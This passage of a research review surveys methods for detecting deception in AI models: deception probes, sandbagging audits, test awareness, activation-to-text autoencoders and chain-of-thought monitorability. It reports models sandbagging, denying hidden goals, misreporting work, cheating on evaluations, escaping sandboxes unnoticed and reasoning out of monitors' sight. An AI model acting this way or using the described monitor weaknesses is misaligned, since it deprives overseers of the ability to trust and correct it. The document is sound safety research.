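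*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) looked for unexpressed facts in much larger models without access to their internals. It tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A fact counted as stored if the model could usually supply it after reading the text that precedes it in the article. It counted as known only if the model usually answered four questions correctly, two of which asked for the fact in reverse, such as which band first played at the Boardwalk.

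GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 25% to 33%. The definitions widen this gap, because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as known only if it answered all four questions correctly. With reasoning, the models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly.

Results from *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) suggest that a text-only monitor may still be able to obtain an answer that is missing from many samples. The researchers drew up to 100 answers per question with reasoning switched on and off. On one set of hard questions, reasoning nearly doubled the share for which Qwen3-32B gave at least one correct answer. The content of the reasoning explained only part of the gain. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning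 with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on those questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning.

Eliciting a fact this way shows that the model can produce it, but not that the model retrieved it during an earlier run. Suppose a monitor asks a copy of the backup agent which unit the time limit uses, and after some reasoning the copy correctly answers "minutes". The original agent may still have set the limit to 3,600 with nothing in its activations at that moment indicating that the number was wrong.

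## Concealment and awareness of being tested

A clean log is weaker evidence of how an agent behaves unobserved if the agent is concealing something, because it may be behaving well only because it expects someone to read the log. Mistakes such as losing count or misremembering a time limit happen whether or not anyone reads it.

Suppose a monitor estimates a 10% chance that an agent has a fault that would make it misuse customer data on 5% of tasks. After 100 tasks without misuse, the estimate falls below 0.1%, because a faulty agent would hardly ever go that long without misusing data. But suppose a faulty agent recognises that it is being checked on nine tasks out of ten and behaves well on those. It would then misuse data on only 0.5% of checked tasks, and after 100 without misuse the estimated chance of a fault would still be about 6%. If it recognised every check, the estimate would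 stay at 10% however long the monitor watched.

### Lies, errors and low scores

Most definitions of deception include an intention to mislead, and nobody has a reliable test for a model's intentions. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) therefore look only for what they call knowing falsehoods, which are statements a model makes while believing them to be false. This definition excludes sincere mistakes and true statements that mislead.

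They accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something. The context may clearly establish the fact, for example through a tool result. The model may reliably give one answer under neutral conditions and a different one under pressure. Or the model may have mastered training material in a way that was possible only by absorbing the fact.

A monitor can catch some falsehoods from the transcript alone. For example, an agent's test run might print three failures before the agent reports that every test passed. Hollinsworth and colleagues call such falsehoods contextual. They call the rest introspective, because whether the words are a lie depends on which model says them. A model that denies having a hidden goal, for example, may be lying, while another that says the same thing may be telling the truth.

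A false statement can be easy to miss even when the context contradicts it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tests in which graders marked some of Claude Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating. The graders at first seemed to be wrong, but closer inspection showed that the model had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from the ones in its code.

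Sandbagging means concealing one's true capabilities. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 chemistry questions correctly. It may openly decline some questions because they look dangerous, which is ordinary caution and visible in the text. It may also make slips, which often disappear if someone asks again. But a model that doesn't know the other answers can give the same hundred replies as one that knows them and hides it. To tell inability from sandbagging, someone has to get the model to perform better.

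Test awareness is a model's representation that someone is evaluating it, whether or not it says so. A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else, so test awareness alone isn't concealment. It is also easily confused with caution. An agent that asks for confirmation before deleting a database may just be treating the deletion as risky. A monitor would have better evidence of test awareness if the agent skipped the confirmation when the same request looked real.

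### An auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether investigators could identify sandbagging models under realistic conditions. The UK AI Security Institute ran the game with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team of three or four people had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests.

Two of the five models underperformed. The rules required each of them to score at least ten percentage points higher on at least one test when its prompt contained a password. The password gave no help with the questions, so the higher score proved that the model already had the ability. The other three models performed normally but could have harmless quirks, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

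In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run deception probes. It caught one of the two sandbaggers, missed the other and flagged all three harmless models, so it classified one of the five models correctly. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It classified two of the five correctly, the same score it would have got by calling every model a sandbagger.

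The transcripts failed to show which models were sandbagging for two reasons. The sandbagging models' answers looked like a weaker model's, so their mistakes raised no suspicion. The quirks also made harmless models look suspicious, and the blue team relied too heavily on these impressions. In an earlier trial with simpler models, text-based methods had mostly worked, though they missed one sandbagger.

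The probes did better, correctly indicating deception in one of the sandbagging models across many tests. This suggests that the model's activations still held a sign of deception that its answers lacked. But the quirks, including the double negatives, also set off the probes. The blue team had no good way to decide what score a harmless model with odd habits should get, so it had trouble trusting the correct readings too.

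Training was the most effective method. After the investigators trained a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test, it performed at its full ability. A developer could use this to remove sandbagging before measuring a model's abilities. Training works less well for detecting sandbagging, because harmless models sometimes improved after the same training. A higher score therefore doesn't show whether a model had been hiding its ability or had just learned the format.

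Five models are too few to estimate how often investigators would succeed, and the red team chose these five to be difficult. Even with a random sample, one correct answer in five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 72%. The game does show that sandbagging can go undetected by a competent team with internal access.

The study by Taylor and colleagues is less informative about sandbagging that arises by accident. Both sandbagging models came from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the red team trained the behaviour into them directly, as a dishonest developer might. The models may not have thought of themselves as sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that reasoned about its strategy could be easier to catch, or harder if it adapted to the investigation.

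### Deception probes and text monitors

Deception probes had performed better when nobody was trying to defeat them. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tested them on a Llama model of the same size in situations such as concealing insider trading and deliberately failing safety tests. The AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of unrelated conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

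However, Apollo Research reports that GPT-4o did about as well as the best probes by reading the transcripts alone, although the researchers had put more work into the probes. Most of the evidence was therefore in the text. The probe also fired when the model honestly confessed to an earlier deception, so it was partly detecting the topic of deception. The 1% false-alarm rate comes from unrelated conversations, which contain few such confessions, so it is probably too low for an agent that discusses its own mistakes.

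In a more demanding comparison, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on 152,980 labelled transcripts, almost all artificial, and tested the probes on agents doing simulated work in two collections of tasks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. In some runs, the agent also had instructions to carry out a hidden side task the user hadn't asked for. The probe had to flag the first step that pursued the side task and every step after it.

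After each step, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They filled in "Yes" and then "No" as the agent's reply, and scored the step by the difference between the two probe readings. Taking the difference cancels any tendency of the probe to give the whole conversation a high or low reading.

The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor. On BashArena the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The difference was much larger at a useful threshold. With false alarms on 1% of harmless steps, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the largest Qwen agent's side-task steps than a monitor that used the large open-weight model Kimi K3. The researchers chose each threshold on the same runs they scored, so both detectors might raise more false alarms on new runs.

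The comparison also gave the two detectors different information. The text monitors received the agent's actions, but not its reasoning or system prompt. The activations came from a context that presumably included the instruction to carry out the side task. Steps before the side task began counted as harmless, so a probe couldn't succeed by detecting the instruction alone. But the probe could use the instruction to recognise the step where the agent carried it out, while the text monitor had to infer what the side task might be. Giving the text monitor the full prompt would have better tested what the activations add.

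One baseline did use the agent's context. It measured the agent's own output probabilities for admitting or denying misconduct, and the best probe flagged more side-task steps than this baseline too. Commercial monitors such as Claude Opus 5.5 did worse mainly because their providers blocked many of the requests, so the comparison doesn't show how well some of the strongest text readers can do.

### The same denial from two models

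The clearest argument for giving a monitor access to a model's internals comes from false statements that it can't identify from the text alone. Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight versions of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, each with a hidden goal that it denied having. One version steered customers who asked about computer chips toward renting them from Bird Labs, a fictional company, but only when the system prompt identified the customer as an enterprise. The researchers compared this version's false denials with its honest denials of goals it didn't have, excluding its written reasoning.

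Although the probe had learned mainly from falsehoods visible in the text, it separated the two with an AUROC of 0.997. The AUROC was at least 0.904 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for a model trained to do badly at mathematics.

But the output probabilities did about as well as the main probe. Across the eight models, the median AUROC was 0.913 for the probabilities of admitting and denying, and 0.908 for the probe. A monitor could therefore detect many of these lies without access to activations, if the service returned output probabilities. An active monitor might also skip the question about goals and ask for advice on renting chips. The transcript would then contain the recommendations for Bird Labs.

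The Bird Labs model also shows how a correct reading could mislead a monitor. When the system prompt marked the customer as a free user, the model didn't promote Bird Labs, and it still denied having the goal. The probe caught only 2% of these denials at a 2% false-alarm rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal in this role. If so, the probe correctly indicated that the model wasn't lying, but an auditor who tested only the free service would have cleared a model that misleads enterprise customers. Similarly, the mathematics model's denials became much easier to detect, with an AUROC of 0.93, once the context contained an example of its hidden behaviour.

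In another test, models developed in China answered 90 politically sensitive questions. Every probe except those on the smallest model separated truthful answers from false ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The researchers class these falsehoods as introspective because they assume the monitor has only Chinese models to read the answers with. But Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled the answers from their text, so a monitor with accurate historical information could identify the false ones from the transcript alone.

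### Reward hacking as an answer is written

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, for example by padding an essay with phrases that a grader favours. The result may look helpful. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) tried to detect reward hacking while the model was still writing.

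They used versions of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, trained on different proportions of reward-hacking examples. Their monitor first re-expresses the activations as a smaller number of features, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each set of activations with only a few active features. A linear classifier then gives each token at each layer a probability of reward hacking, and the monitor averages them:

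$$P(\text{hack}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|\,|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} p_{t,\ell}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of layers and $\mathcal{T}$ the set of tokens. An average of 0.5 or more counts as reward hacking.

The classifiers learned only from models whose training data contained 0% or 100% reward-hacking examples. On models trained with 5% to 90% of such examples, the monitor's F1 score ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases detected, and it depends heavily on how common the cases are. If 90% of a model's answers were reward hacking, a monitor that flagged every answer would score 0.95.

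The study took its ground-truth labels from GPT-4o, which read the finished answers. It can therefore show that detection from activations often matches a text reader's judgment, but not that it catches reward hacking better. Activations could still give an earlier warning, though how early depends on the model. In Llama the signal was highest near the start of the reasoning, while in Qwen it rose toward the end. In Falcon it came late when few of the training examples were reward hacking, and was more evenly spread when many were.

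A more basic problem is that the classifiers learned to tell which version of the model was running, not whether a particular answer was a hack. Training changes a model's activations in many ways, and some of those changes may appear in its honest answers too. Wilhelm and colleagues found that the monitor's score rose with the share of reward-hacking examples in a model's training, but we would expect that whether the monitor detected hacking or traces of the training. Comparing honest and hacked answers from the same version would help show which it detected.

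### When a model says that it is being tested

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) separately examines how inclined a model is to distinguish tests from real use and how able it is to do so. A model may be able to recognise a test if asked, yet never bring it up on its own.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can change what it does. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights September 25*, a research digest, summarises experiments in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Removing statements of test awareness raised the rate of covert rule-breaking from 13.2% to 24.2%. Adding such statements lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

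An outsider can run a similar experiment without touching the reasoning. peralice took a task designed to tempt agents into cheating and added one line to the prompt to tell them that the environment was part of a benchmark that measured behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Because the prompt announced the test, the experiment also didn't measure whether the models could recognise one on their own, which is harder.

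A model may state in its reasoning that it is being tested, but say otherwise when asked directly. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A monitor that accepted the model's reasoning as sincere would have recorded test awareness, although the reasoning may have been closer to an excuse.

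### Putting activations into words

To look for unstated test awareness, researchers at Anthropic used a method that describes a model's activations in English. A probe can find only the property its builder chose, whereas these descriptions can include things that nobody thought to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains how the method works.

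A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model. The first, the verbaliser, receives the activations from one token and one layer in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a description of them. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the original numbers. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction accurate. The researchers measure this by the fraction of variance explained,

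$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

where $h$ is the original list of activations, $\hat{h}$ the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average over many texts. Always guessing the average gives 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. For three Claude models, the method reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The researchers therefore first trained the verbaliser on ordinary text summaries and penalised it for drifting from that style. Some early runs without the summaries had produced garbled text. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so the pair doesn't seem to rely on a private code.

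The descriptions still contain many false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only claims about the text the model had read, because no one can look up the right answer for claims about its thinking.

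### Test awareness that goes unsaid

To measure unspoken test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, researchers described the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript. They counted a transcript as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions indicated that the model took the situation for an evaluation. More than 5% of transcripts were test-aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. The method also flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

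The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that the method found signs of test awareness on 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations. Some descriptions included the benchmark's name. A person familiar with SWE-bench could presumably recognise many of those problems too, but the transcript contains no evidence that the model had done so.

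Two experiments suggest that it had. Adding a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations made the descriptions mention tests more often, and subtracting it made them mention tests less often. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate of these mentions or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

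Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use, but not that the state is a belief about being tested. A state that tracked how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it has the format of a benchmark, would respond to all of these changes in the same way as such a belief, because more realistic prompts are also less artificial. The distinction matters for monitoring because a model could register that a question is oddly worded without concluding that anyone is grading its behaviour.

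The method can also miss awareness that is plain in the text. In one evaluation, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, and the researchers check whether it resorts to blackmail. The model mentioned the possibility of a test more often than the descriptions did. The descriptions covered only fifty tokens of a response thousands of tokens long, but even those for tokens right next to the model's statement didn't reflect it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions. A figure of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

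Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether an autoencoder's descriptions of activations can separate a true account from a false one. He used a publicly released autoencoder and scored the descriptions with its own reconstructor. This should favour the method, because the reconstructor's output can be compared with the actual activations. True descriptions scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But they scored higher than false versions that differed in a single claim only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That margin could easily be chance, since there were only 35 cases and the standard error was 6.7 points.

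This pattern arises because training rewards descriptions that lead the reconstructor close to the right activations, and changing one claim in a long description may hardly affect the result. But one claim, such as "the model thinks this is a test", may be the only part that matters to a monitor. Denamganaï's false versions concerned only the content of conversations, so claims about a model's thinking remain untested.

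### From research to system cards

Anthropic now reports internal measures of test awareness when it releases a model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the figures in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's safety tests. An investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

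These percentages differ from the autoencoder results because they also require an effect on the model's actions. The investigator reviewed the transcripts as well as the internal readings, so the score doesn't isolate what the activations contributed. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether the model would behave slightly worse or much worse in ordinary use.

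The autoencoders also provided a possible example of concealment in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. During training, the model had instructions to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and set a variable in its script declaring that it hadn't. The descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader. A careful reader could have found the contradiction in the script itself, so the activations added only evidence of a motive.

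### The case for white-box detection and its limits

FAR.AI's deception team argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) that without reliable ways to detect deception, nobody can trust an evaluation to reveal a model's true dispositions. Apollo Research (2026) notes that the EU's Code of Practice calls for test methods that minimise the risk of deception by the model, and describes test awareness as a challenge for evaluations.

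Monitoring without internal access may also be getting weaker. It usually involves one model reviewing another's actions and written reasoning (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from pre-release tests that many of the properties this depends on are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. Probes don't need the reasoning to be readable, and they need far less compute than a second large model.

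One probe may not be enough to detect every type of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports that a single general deception probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type improved it by 0.108. The researchers chose those probes with hindsight, and someone monitoring a model seldom knows in advance which type of deception to expect.

Earlier results with hidden goals were also less encouraging. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite one study in which probes were ineffective in the same hidden-goal setting where theirs succeeded, and another in which internal methods didn't help an automated auditor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' auditing agents, however, could use an autoencoder to trace a model's odd behaviour to its cause without access to the training data. The choice of layer mattered, because an autoencoder trained on a later layer described some of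 the model's biases but never the idea that linked them.

Jordan Taylor's personal view is that auditors today can usually find a hidden goal if the model is aware of having it, for instance by using white-box techniques. Taylor adds that auditing may be unusually easy at present, because models are likely to get better at subverting oversight and recognising their situation.

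## The model's written reasoning and its reports about itself

A model can describe its own state, either in the reasoning it writes before it acts or in its answer to a direct question. A monitor reads both as text, if the service shows the reasoning. The model may have information about itself that no outside reader has, in which case its description would be better evidence than anyone else's reading of the log. Whether the description is better evidence depends on how the model produced it.

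### Reasoning that the model needs

Suppose the backup agent is looking for a lost file. The first server's index points to a second server, whose index points to a third, and so on through a hundred servers. All the indexes are in the agent's context, but each lookup depends on the result of the one before.

Each layer in a model can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but not what higher layers computed. Each lookup that depends on an earlier one therefore has to happen in a higher layer, and a long enough chain of lookups needs more layers than the model has. To continue, the model has to write down an intermediate result, such as "server 23", which the lowest layer can then take as input.

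If the agent writes "server 23" and then finds the file, it very probably used that step in its computation. Changing the text to "server 24" would make it search elsewhere. With only two servers, the agent could find the file without writing anything. Any explanation it did write could be wrong or incomplete without affecting the answer.

AI Digest's *What's your AI thinking?* describes a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues in which models often gave answers inconsistent with their written reasoning. This happened less often when the models were smaller or the tasks harder, a pattern AI Digest calls "faithfulness by necessity". Written reasoning is faithful, in this sense, when it matches what produced the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, treats written reasoning as useful but fragile and imperfect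 evidence.

A developer can test whether a model needs its written reasoning by removing it and checking whether the answer changes. A changed answer doesn't show that the model used the content of the reasoning, because a model can benefit from extra text without using its content. Repeating "Let me think." made Gemini 2.5 Flash more accurate on hard questions. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 77% of competition mathematics problems correctly with no written working, and that adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised this by 12 percentage points. The extra tokens presumably let the model do more calculations in parallel, but not a longer chain of them. A better test therefore keeps the reasoning the same length and changes its content.

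Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning to complete a task, that reasoning can omit the information most useful to a monitor. For example, an agent that breaks into a server to copy the answers to a test may have to write out the technical steps because the break-in is long and difficult, but the decision to cheat may be simple enough to make without writing anything.

### What a reader gains from the reasoning

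UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well an observer can judge, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether this is what people intended. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by researchers at OpenAI, proposes three ways to test it:

- In an intervention test, the researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to judge whether the change affected the answer.
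- In a process test, only a few methods can solve the task, and the monitor has to identify the one that the model used.
- In an outcome-property test, the finished output settles whether the model did a certain thing, such as complete a secret side task, and the monitor has to detect this from the reasoning.

The monitor's score is the share of positive cases it flags multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, one that flips a coin scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores 1. The score doesn't depend on how rare the positive cases are. A monitor that catches 90% of bad steps and wrongly flags 1% of the others would score 0.89, even if bad steps were so rare that 11 of every 12 alarms were false.

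Monitors that read the reasoning did better than monitors that saw only the actions. The researchers found that frontier models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. A developer could therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model would have similar ability and be easier to monitor, but it would use more compute in total.

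*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* includes a task in which GPT-6 Astra monitored other agents for sabotage. With a threshold set for 1.5% false alarms, the monitor caught 54% of the sabotage when it saw only the agents' actions and 99% when it could also read their reasoning. Reading the reasoning gives this advantage only as long as agents write down what they are doing.

### Solving problems without writing

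In December 2026, UK AISI published results from its pre-release tests, including how hard a problem models can solve without writing out their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. No model tested earlier had solved problems that would take such a student more than an estimated six minutes.

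*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reached a similar figure by a rougher method. It estimates how long people take to do tasks that the model gets right half the time when it has to answer immediately. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, so those gave little information about where it starts to fail, and the first fit gave an implausible 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them, which lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. They consider 15 to 40 minutes likely, compared with three minutes for the earlier GPT-5.5. They had previously forecast that models would reach 30 minutes at the end of the decade.

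The estimate can't be precise because it depends on imaginary data, but the real scores show a clear improvement over GPT-5.5. When the models worked without writing anything out, accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 39% for GPT-5.5 to 77% for Astra. On lookup chains of up to ten steps, like the search through the servers, it rose from 63% to 100%. Astra still solved only 31% of the sudoku puzzles. The fit that gave 19 minutes for a 50% success rate gave only a minute and a half for 80%, so unwritten work on longer problems is still unreliable.

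The trend makes a thought's absence from a transcript weaker evidence that the model didn't have it. A person could decide to hide a failed test in a few seconds, so the absence of that decision from the written reasoning is hardly any evidence that the model didn't consider it. But a model would probably still have to write down much of the work for an attack that would take an expert two days to work out, so finding no trace of one is some evidence that the model didn't work it out.

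Models are also getting better at controlling their written reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor and found that the models struggled to control it. 凤凰网科技 reports that in UK AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models do this unprompted. According to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted by The Stack, the model's reasoning is shorter and often leaves out or weakens the evidence a monitor needs.

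OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better can do more without writing out their reasoning, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over its written reasoning. OpenAI calls the ability to work without written reasoning and the ability to control it imperfect proxies for monitorability, but still expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they improve.

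Monitoring actions instead of reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem. UK AISI had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The version tested had its safeguards turned off, and it refused to try in 64% of all runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

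### Can a model observe its own states?

Asking a model directly may reveal states that it never writes about unprompted. The answer is valuable to a monitor if the model can introspect, meaning that it has information about its states that an observer cannot get from its behaviour. An agent that says "I have been going in circles" after restarting the same service four times may have introspected, or it may have inferred this from the log, as an observer could.

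*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection. The first is privileged access, meaning that clues in the input can't be enough to produce the report. The second is that the model must represent something about its own representations, such as "I guessed that answer", and not just use them. A model that classifies a film review as negative uses its internal representation of the review's tone, but that alone isn't introspection.

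Binder and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. According to Singh and colleagues, a model fine-tuned for the task predicted its own behaviour better than another model with the same information could predict it. For example, a model might be asked whether its answer to a riddle would begin with a vowel. An outsider who had studied thousands of the model's answers could make a good guess, but the model could solve the riddle silently and check the first letter.

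That would be privileged access, since only the model runs on those weights. It wouldn't satisfy the second condition, because the model would be simulating its behaviour without observing any of its states. Binder and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. A monitor that can query the model could ask the riddle instead of asking for a prediction. Self-prediction would be more useful for situations a monitor can't safely stage, such as an agent having real control of a power grid, but an agent that wanted to hide its intentions could still give a false prediction.

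In a 2025 experiment also described by Singh and colleagues, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned models to give randomly chosen weights to the features of a decision. The models then reported those weights accurately, under strong controls against inferring them from the input. This is encouraging for monitoring an agent's lasting preferences, such as how much weight the trading agent gives to profit. But the models may have stored a fact about themselves during training and recalled it later. If so, the trading agent could report a preference acquired in training but miss one that had shifted over the past ten quarters.

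### Inserting a concept into the activations

Lindsey (2025), at Anthropic, tested whether Claude models notice a change to their own activations. Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its "mind" and would do so in some trials. In those trials, Lindsey added a list of numbers representing a concept to the activations, then asked the model whether it detected anything. The models rarely reported an injection when there was none, and they detected a nontrivial share of the real ones.

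The prompt is the same with and without an injection, so an observer who sees only the prompt can't tell the trials apart. The experiment therefore meets the first condition by design. Singh and colleagues object that it doesn't show that the second condition is met. "Someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" were both true in every trial with an injection and both false in every other trial. A model that could detect only that something was unusual would have given the same answers.

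To separate the two explanations, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone and instead put an odd instruction in the prompt, telling the model it was obsessed with a certain concept. They used open-weight models because outsiders have no access to the Claude model that Lindsey tested. When the only choices were "injection" and "no injection", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they also often reported an injection after the odd instruction.

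The researchers then added a third answer option for changes to the prompt. Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen-3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B, which had largely reproduced the original result, failed this version too. According to Singh and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that models could detect an injection but couldn't identify the concept.

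There are good defences of the original experiment. Claude may be better at this task than the open models, and the new experiment can't rule that out. A model might also observe a state correctly without knowing where it came from, which it would need to know to tell an injection from an odd prompt. Singh and colleagues accept this second point, and they don't conclude that the models lack introspection. They also note that the researchers they criticise define introspection by what a model can do, which makes those researchers' claim weaker than the one Singh and colleagues reject.

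The dispute over the second condition matters little for monitoring, because a model that reliably reported unusual activations would be useful even if a simple threshold inside it produced the reports. The more serious problem is that nobody injects concepts into a working agent. Its state changes through the text it reads, as with the odd instruction, and a monitor with the full prompt can read that text too. The experiments also don't test whether a model would detect a gradual change in its state over hundreds of steps.

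Another kind of experiment fails even the first condition. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) measured how far a model's activations lay along a chosen direction as it read short sentences about good and bad behaviour. They sorted the sentences into two groups by this measurement, gave the model some labelled examples, and had it label new sentences. It did well, apparently by reading its own activations. But when Singh and colleagues chose the direction by training a probe on shuffled labels, so that it matched no obvious meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the larger group. For directions chosen without labels, a simple classifier given only the words did as well as the model.

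They got a similar result for an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), in which models reported how strongly they held a belief that their context contradicted, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Each report placed the belief in one of three groups. Llama 3 70B put the correct belief in the right group 46% of the time, and a classifier that saw only the names involved did so 50% of the time. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 48% and 57%. Someone with only the two names and no access to the model could therefore estimate the strength of its belief at least as well as the model could.

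### Asking a model whether it cheated

Models should be able to report their actions more easily than their activations, because their actions are in their context. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* tested this on cybersecurity tasks in which models had to find a hidden code by hacking within set rules. The Institute defined cheating as any action outside those rules, such as searching the internet for solutions or attacking the evaluation software. A language model checked the transcripts and may have missed some attempts, so the Institute treats the counts as minimums.

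*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated at least some of the time. When UK AISI asked the models about their attempts to cheat, they didn't consistently acknowledge them, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. Some models described their actions accurately but said that the rules allowed them. UK AISI notes that this may be a genuine misunderstanding, so a failure to confess was not necessarily a lie.

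The written reasoning was no more dependable, since models often cheated without reasoning about it in writing. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the cheating step, because it decides how much to reason for each action. In other cases, a model considered in writing whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway, which a monitor reading the reasoning could have caught.

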